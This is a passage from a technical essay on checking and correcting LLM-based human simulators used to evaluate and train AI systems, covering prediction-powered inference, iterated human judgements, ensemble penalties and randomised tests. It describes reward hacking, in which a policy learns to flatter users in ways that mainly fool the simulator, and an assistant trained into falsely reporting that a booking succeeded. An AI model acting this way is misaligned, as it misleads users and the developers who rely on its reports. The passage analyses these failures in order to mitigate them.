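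More accurate prediction helps a developer whether the goal is for patients to understand a diagnosis or for customers to buy a product they don't need. In the earlier calculation of the best of 100 outputs, raising the correlation between simulated and real reactions from 0.38 to 0.85 more than doubles the real gain for either goal.

Restricting access to the simulator would not fully contain the risk, because a model trained with it learns some of what it predicts about people. Once the model has learned which arguments work, it can use them without the simulator. In El and Zou's experiments, models that also learned to predict the audience's comments usually wrote more persuasive messages than models that learned only from the audience's choices. Their average win rate against those models was 50.2% in sales, 51.2% in elections and 51.6% on social media. These differences are small, and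 the training used only 20 simulated people.

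## Checking and correcting a simulator with human data

Developers who train an AI against a simulator usually have some human data to check it with. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using such data. In *heuristic validation*, researchers show that simulated results resemble human ones in some cases and assume that they will in similar cases. In *statistical calibration*, they use people's responses to measure the simulator's error and correct the estimate for it. Only calibration comes with a guarantee, but that guarantee does not cover everything a training run needs.

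### Why resemblance is not enough

Most published tests of simulators are heuristic. They report a correlation, a matching success rate or readers' failure to spot the simulated reply. The replications by Cui and colleagues, mentioned earlier, show how such tests can mislead. Hullman and colleagues report that, depending on the model, the simulated participants reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A developer who checked only effects known to exist would have been impressed by the simulator and missed these false positives.

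Small errors can also badly distort a comparison if they differ between the things being compared. Suppose two coaches are equally good, but a simulator rates the new one 2 points too high and the old one 2 points too low. Its average error is zero, yet it shows a 4-point improvement. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but a regression on those labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

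Replacing people outright with simulations is valid under two conditions, which Hullman and colleagues take from Ludwig and colleagues. The test material must be absent from the model's training data, and the model's errors must not change the quantity being estimated. Developers can meet the first condition by using material written after the model's training ended. Confirming the second generally requires the human results that the simulation was supposed to replace.

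### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) assumes that the simulator is wrong and measures by how much. In an invented example, a developer wants to know the average rating, out of 100, that users would give a new health coach.

1. The simulator predicts ratings for 10,000 of the service's users, and the average is 78.
2. A random sample of 200 other users try the coach, and their average rating is 66.
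3. The simulator also predicts ratings for those 200 people. Its average for them is 77, which is 11 points too high.
4. The developer subtracts 11 from 78 and gets 67.

In symbols, with f for a predicted rating, Y for a real one, N simulated cases and n people,

estimate = the average of f over the N cases + the average of (Y − f) over the n people.

If the simulator is too generous, the second term is negative and cancels the generosity on average. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance, from which the standard error is

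SE = √(σ_f² / N + σ_e² / n),

where σ_f is the standard deviation of the predictions and σ_e that of the differences between real and predicted ratings. Suppose real ratings have a standard deviation of 20, predictions 12 and the differences 16, which implies a correlation of 0.6 between real and predicted ratings. Then SE = √(144/10,000 + 256/200) = 1.14. With the 200 people alone, it would be 20/√200 = 1.41. The 95% interval narrows from 66 ± 2.8 to 67 ± 2.2, a precision that would otherwise take about 309 people. The simulator alone has a standard error of only 0.12, but its very precise answer is about 11 points too high.

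How much a simulator reduces the number of people needed depends on how well it predicts which people will give high ratings. When there are many more simulated cases than people, the fractional reduction is about the square of the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, provided the developer gives the predictions the best weight.

| Correlation between predicted and real ratings | People needed to match 200 without a simulator |
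|---|---|
| 0.20 | 192 |
| 0.38 | 171 |
| 0.60 | 128 |
| 0.85 | 56 |

The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they imitated, which would save 8 participants out of 200. The simulated satisfaction ratings of Naous and colleagues had a correlation of 0.38, which would save 29. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 was between average effects across experiments, so it doesn't justify using the last row for individual people.

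A weak simulator can make the estimate less precise than using human ratings alone. If its predictions vary as much as real ratings but correlate with them at only 0.20, the plain formula gives a standard error of 1.80. The usual remedy is to multiply the predictions by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. Here λ is about 0.2, and the standard error falls to 1.39, barely better than with people alone.

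Savings in real studies have been small. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. In a study of two social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) estimated averages for 83 survey outcomes on opinions and health. Models trained on survey answers gave the equivalent of 7 to 12% more respondents, and language models gave less. Better simulators would help only up to a point, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

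A developer can also check whether the language model is the best predictor available. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a language model's *equivalent sample size*, the number of human examples a conventional model would need to predict equally well. If that number is 300 and the developer already has 1,000 examples, the conventional model is probably the better choice.

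Training mostly requires comparing outputs, so a different correlation matters. Chen and colleagues show that if each person tries two coaches, the saving depends on how well the simulator predicts the difference between that person's two ratings. A simulator that identifies generous raters could predict every rating fairly well and still fail to predict which coach someone will prefer. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of 5,000 prompts that found a similar problem with AI judges. The overall correlation between a judge's scores and the human labels greatly overstated the judge's ability to pick the best of four answers, because some prompts got high scores whatever the answer.

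PPI also requires the 200 people and the 10,000 simulated cases to represent the same population. Data from healthy paid volunteers can't correct predictions about patients with chronic pain unless the developer can reweight the sample to resemble those patients.

### Why the guarantee weakens in training

The correction of −11 points applies to the coach that the 200 people tried. Suppose further training raises the simulated average from 78 to 90. With the old correction, the new coach appears to score 79, a gain of 12 points. But if training has taught it to flatter users in a way that works mainly on the simulator, a new sample of people might rate it 68. The correction would then be −22, and the gain about 1 point, too small to distinguish from none.

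Training favours outputs that the simulator overrates, so the correction tends to grow and has to be estimated again on the policy's current outputs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reviews earlier work that used a judge's probabilities as rewards, and points out that none of it measured how well calibrated those probabilities were on the policy's own outputs during reinforcement learning.

Even an up-to-date correction doesn't improve the reward by itself. Subtracting 22 points from every score leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, and GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway. To change what the policy learns, the developer needs to know which outputs the simulator overrates. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that fit a model of the error,

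b(x) = the average of (simulated − human response) for cases like x,

and subtract it from each prediction. If x includes the AI's output, the result could serve as a reward. But b is then another learned model, fitted to earlier outputs, and training can exploit its mistakes too.

### Fresh human judgements at intervals

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people to judge the policy's latest outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, this model compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on its choices, then trained a policy using the smaller model's scores as the reward.

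In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, every way of combining the data kept the score positive at similar distances. Keeping all the comparisons worked best, but using only the newest 1,000 also helped a lot, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

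The timing of the checks also matters. Policies that restarted from the original model each round did best, while those that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Developers should therefore save earlier versions and check with people before the policy has moved far from the original model.

The stand-in for people never changed, so the experiment can't show how well this works when users adapt to the AI. Suh and colleagues propose a similar cycle for user simulators, in which developers release the assistant, collect new conversations and retrain the simulator on them. They did not test it, but Koster and colleagues used a similar cycle successfully in their coin-sharing game.

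Small samples often miss rare harm. If an assistant seriously harms one user in 1,000, a random sample of 200 users has an 82% chance of including nobody it harms (0.999²⁰⁰). To find more of these cases, developers can ask people to judge suspicious or unusually high-scoring outputs more often, as long as they record each output's chance of selection and weight the judgements accordingly. This helps only with harm that the people judging can recognise at the time.

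### Several simulators and a penalty for disagreement

Developers can also score each output with several simulators and lower the reward when they disagree, for example by using

reward = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose three simulators give reply A scores of 6, 6 and 6, and reply B scores of 9, 8 and 4. B has the higher average, but with k = 1, subtracting the standard deviation reduces its reward to 7 − 2.2 = 4.8. A's reward stays at 6, so training favours A. The penalty protects against replies that exploit only one or two of the simulators, but it is zero if all three give a flattering reply 9.

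Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the simulated judges share. Three scores of 9 could mean that the reply deserves a 9, or that it deserves a 5 and every judge scored it 4 points too high. Only evidence from outside the group can distinguish the two cases. But if that evidence is a noisy human rating, the noise makes all the judges look wrong together. To separate this noise from real shared error, Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing the judges with two independent measures of quality.

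As with simulated people, adding more judges does not remove the errors they share. If their errors are equally large and have an average correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Research that Afrin and Shihab cite found that combining reward models guards against their errors better when the models already differ before learning to score answers. Using judges with different base models and different human data is therefore likely to help more than giving one model different prompts.

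When simulators are too similar, a disagreement penalty can miss errors they share, as the customer-service results show. With three leading models playing the customer, an agent's success rates were within 2 points of one another, so the penalty would have been very small. Yet those rates were about 20 points above the figure that Phan and colleagues report for people, although that figure may come from an older agent. Two small Qwen models with no special training as users gave rates of about 48%, roughly 15 points below the human figure. Including one of them would have revealed a large disagreement, but would not have shown which side was closer to real customers.

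Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not significantly improve on using only the newest one. Combining them helped more with larger reward models, especially when the policy was rewarded according to the lowest score any of them gave.

Disagreement can also be legitimate, as when people want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when the models disagree with each other or when the annotators do, though the annotators in its experiments are simulated. If real people disagree because they want different things, this penalty could teach an assistant to avoid any answer that someone might dislike.

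### Limits on how far the policy may move

A penalty on KL divergence, or stopping early, keeps the policy near outputs that people have already judged. This reduces the need for new human data but also limits how much the policy can improve. Both methods are less reliable when errors are heavy-tailed, as described earlier, or when harm is concentrated in a few conversations.

Suppose a booking tool fails in 1% of conversations. The original assistant falsely reports success in a tenth of those cases, and training makes it do so in all of them. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is ln(10), or 2.3, in the affected conversations, but only 0.023 averaged over all conversations. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the first policy's score collapsed at a divergence of about 200. A limit on average divergence strict enough to prevent the increase in false reports would also prevent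 almost all useful learning.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its original version during early training on fixed data can increase reward hacking (gaming of the reward) when the model later learns from new outputs that its reward model scores unreliably. This challenges the assumption that such caution makes later training safer.

### Simulators kept out of training

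Testing an assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in its training can reveal tricks that work only on the training simulator. Suh and colleagues tested two assistants with a held-out simulator trained on later conversations, in which people talked to different AI models. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scored 73.0, and the one trained with the learned simulator scored 82.8. This ranking matched people's preference for the second assistant.

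The held-out simulator was less reliable about the size of the improvement. The untrained assistant scored 61.1, so training with the role-player appeared to add almost 12 points, but people showed no clear preference for the trained assistant. A rise in the held-out score is therefore weak evidence that users will notice any benefit. The held-out simulator also loses its value if the developer keeps using it to choose between versions, because the chosen versions will increasingly be ones that score well because of its errors.

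A control run can help show whether the reward caused an improvement. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* notes that Qwen models sometimes improve in reinforcement learning even when their rewards are random, and that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts how well training with it will go. Its experiments therefore compare each reward with random rewards at one extreme and an answer key at the other. Conversations about people's lives have no answer key, but a developer can still train a copy of the model on random rewards. If that copy improves as much as the one trained on the simulator's rewards, the simulator did not contribute to the improvement.

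### A final randomised test with people

Before release, the developer can randomly assign new users to the old or the trained assistant and compare an outcome chosen in advance. This test requires no assumptions about the simulator, but it can require many people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the formula from Chen and colleagues gives about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Adding simulated predictions would reduce this to about 450 if they correlate with real ratings at 0.6, but only to about 670 if they correlate at 0.2.

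The participants should be people whose responses were not used to train the simulator or choose the final version. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions on separate samples, each with a standard error of 1.14 points, the best-scoring version will on average look about 2 points better than it is. Testing that version on a new sample removes this bias.

Randomising individuals misses effects that spread from one person to another. In the earlier office example, giving an assistant to half the staff would also affect their colleagues in the comparison group, so the developer would have to randomise whole offices.

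Slow effects are harder to test. A two-week trial of a companion chatbot cannot detect isolation that takes six months to develop. PPI cannot estimate it either, because there are no six-month human outcomes to correct the predictions. The developer can keep a random group of users on the old assistant after releasing the new one and follow both groups, but a newer version may have replaced the one under study by the time the results arrive.

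### Matching the evidence to the use

Using a simulator to find faults takes much less evidence than some other uses. If a simulated customer makes a booking agent charge someone twice, the developer can reproduce the fault, whether or not real customers talk that way. Ranking options takes more evidence, because simulators are least reliable when the options are close. Hullman and colleagues cite four simulated experiments that got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right and failed on two of the smaller ones. Using a simulator as a reward in training takes the most evidence, because training keeps producing outputs that nobody has checked.

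| Use | Evidence it requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs | A person or an exact check confirms each fault | Real users trigger faults that simulated users do not |
| Ranking options | The simulator has ranked similar options as people do, and people test the shortlist | It discards the best option before anyone sees it |
| Estimating effects | A random sample of the intended users responds to the same outputs, and PPI corrects the estimate | The sample misses rare harm, or the effect changes later |
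| Supplying reward | People repeatedly judge the current policy's outputs, and the final version beats the old one in a randomised test on an outcome worth improving | Harm develops more slowly than the test, or spreads between people |
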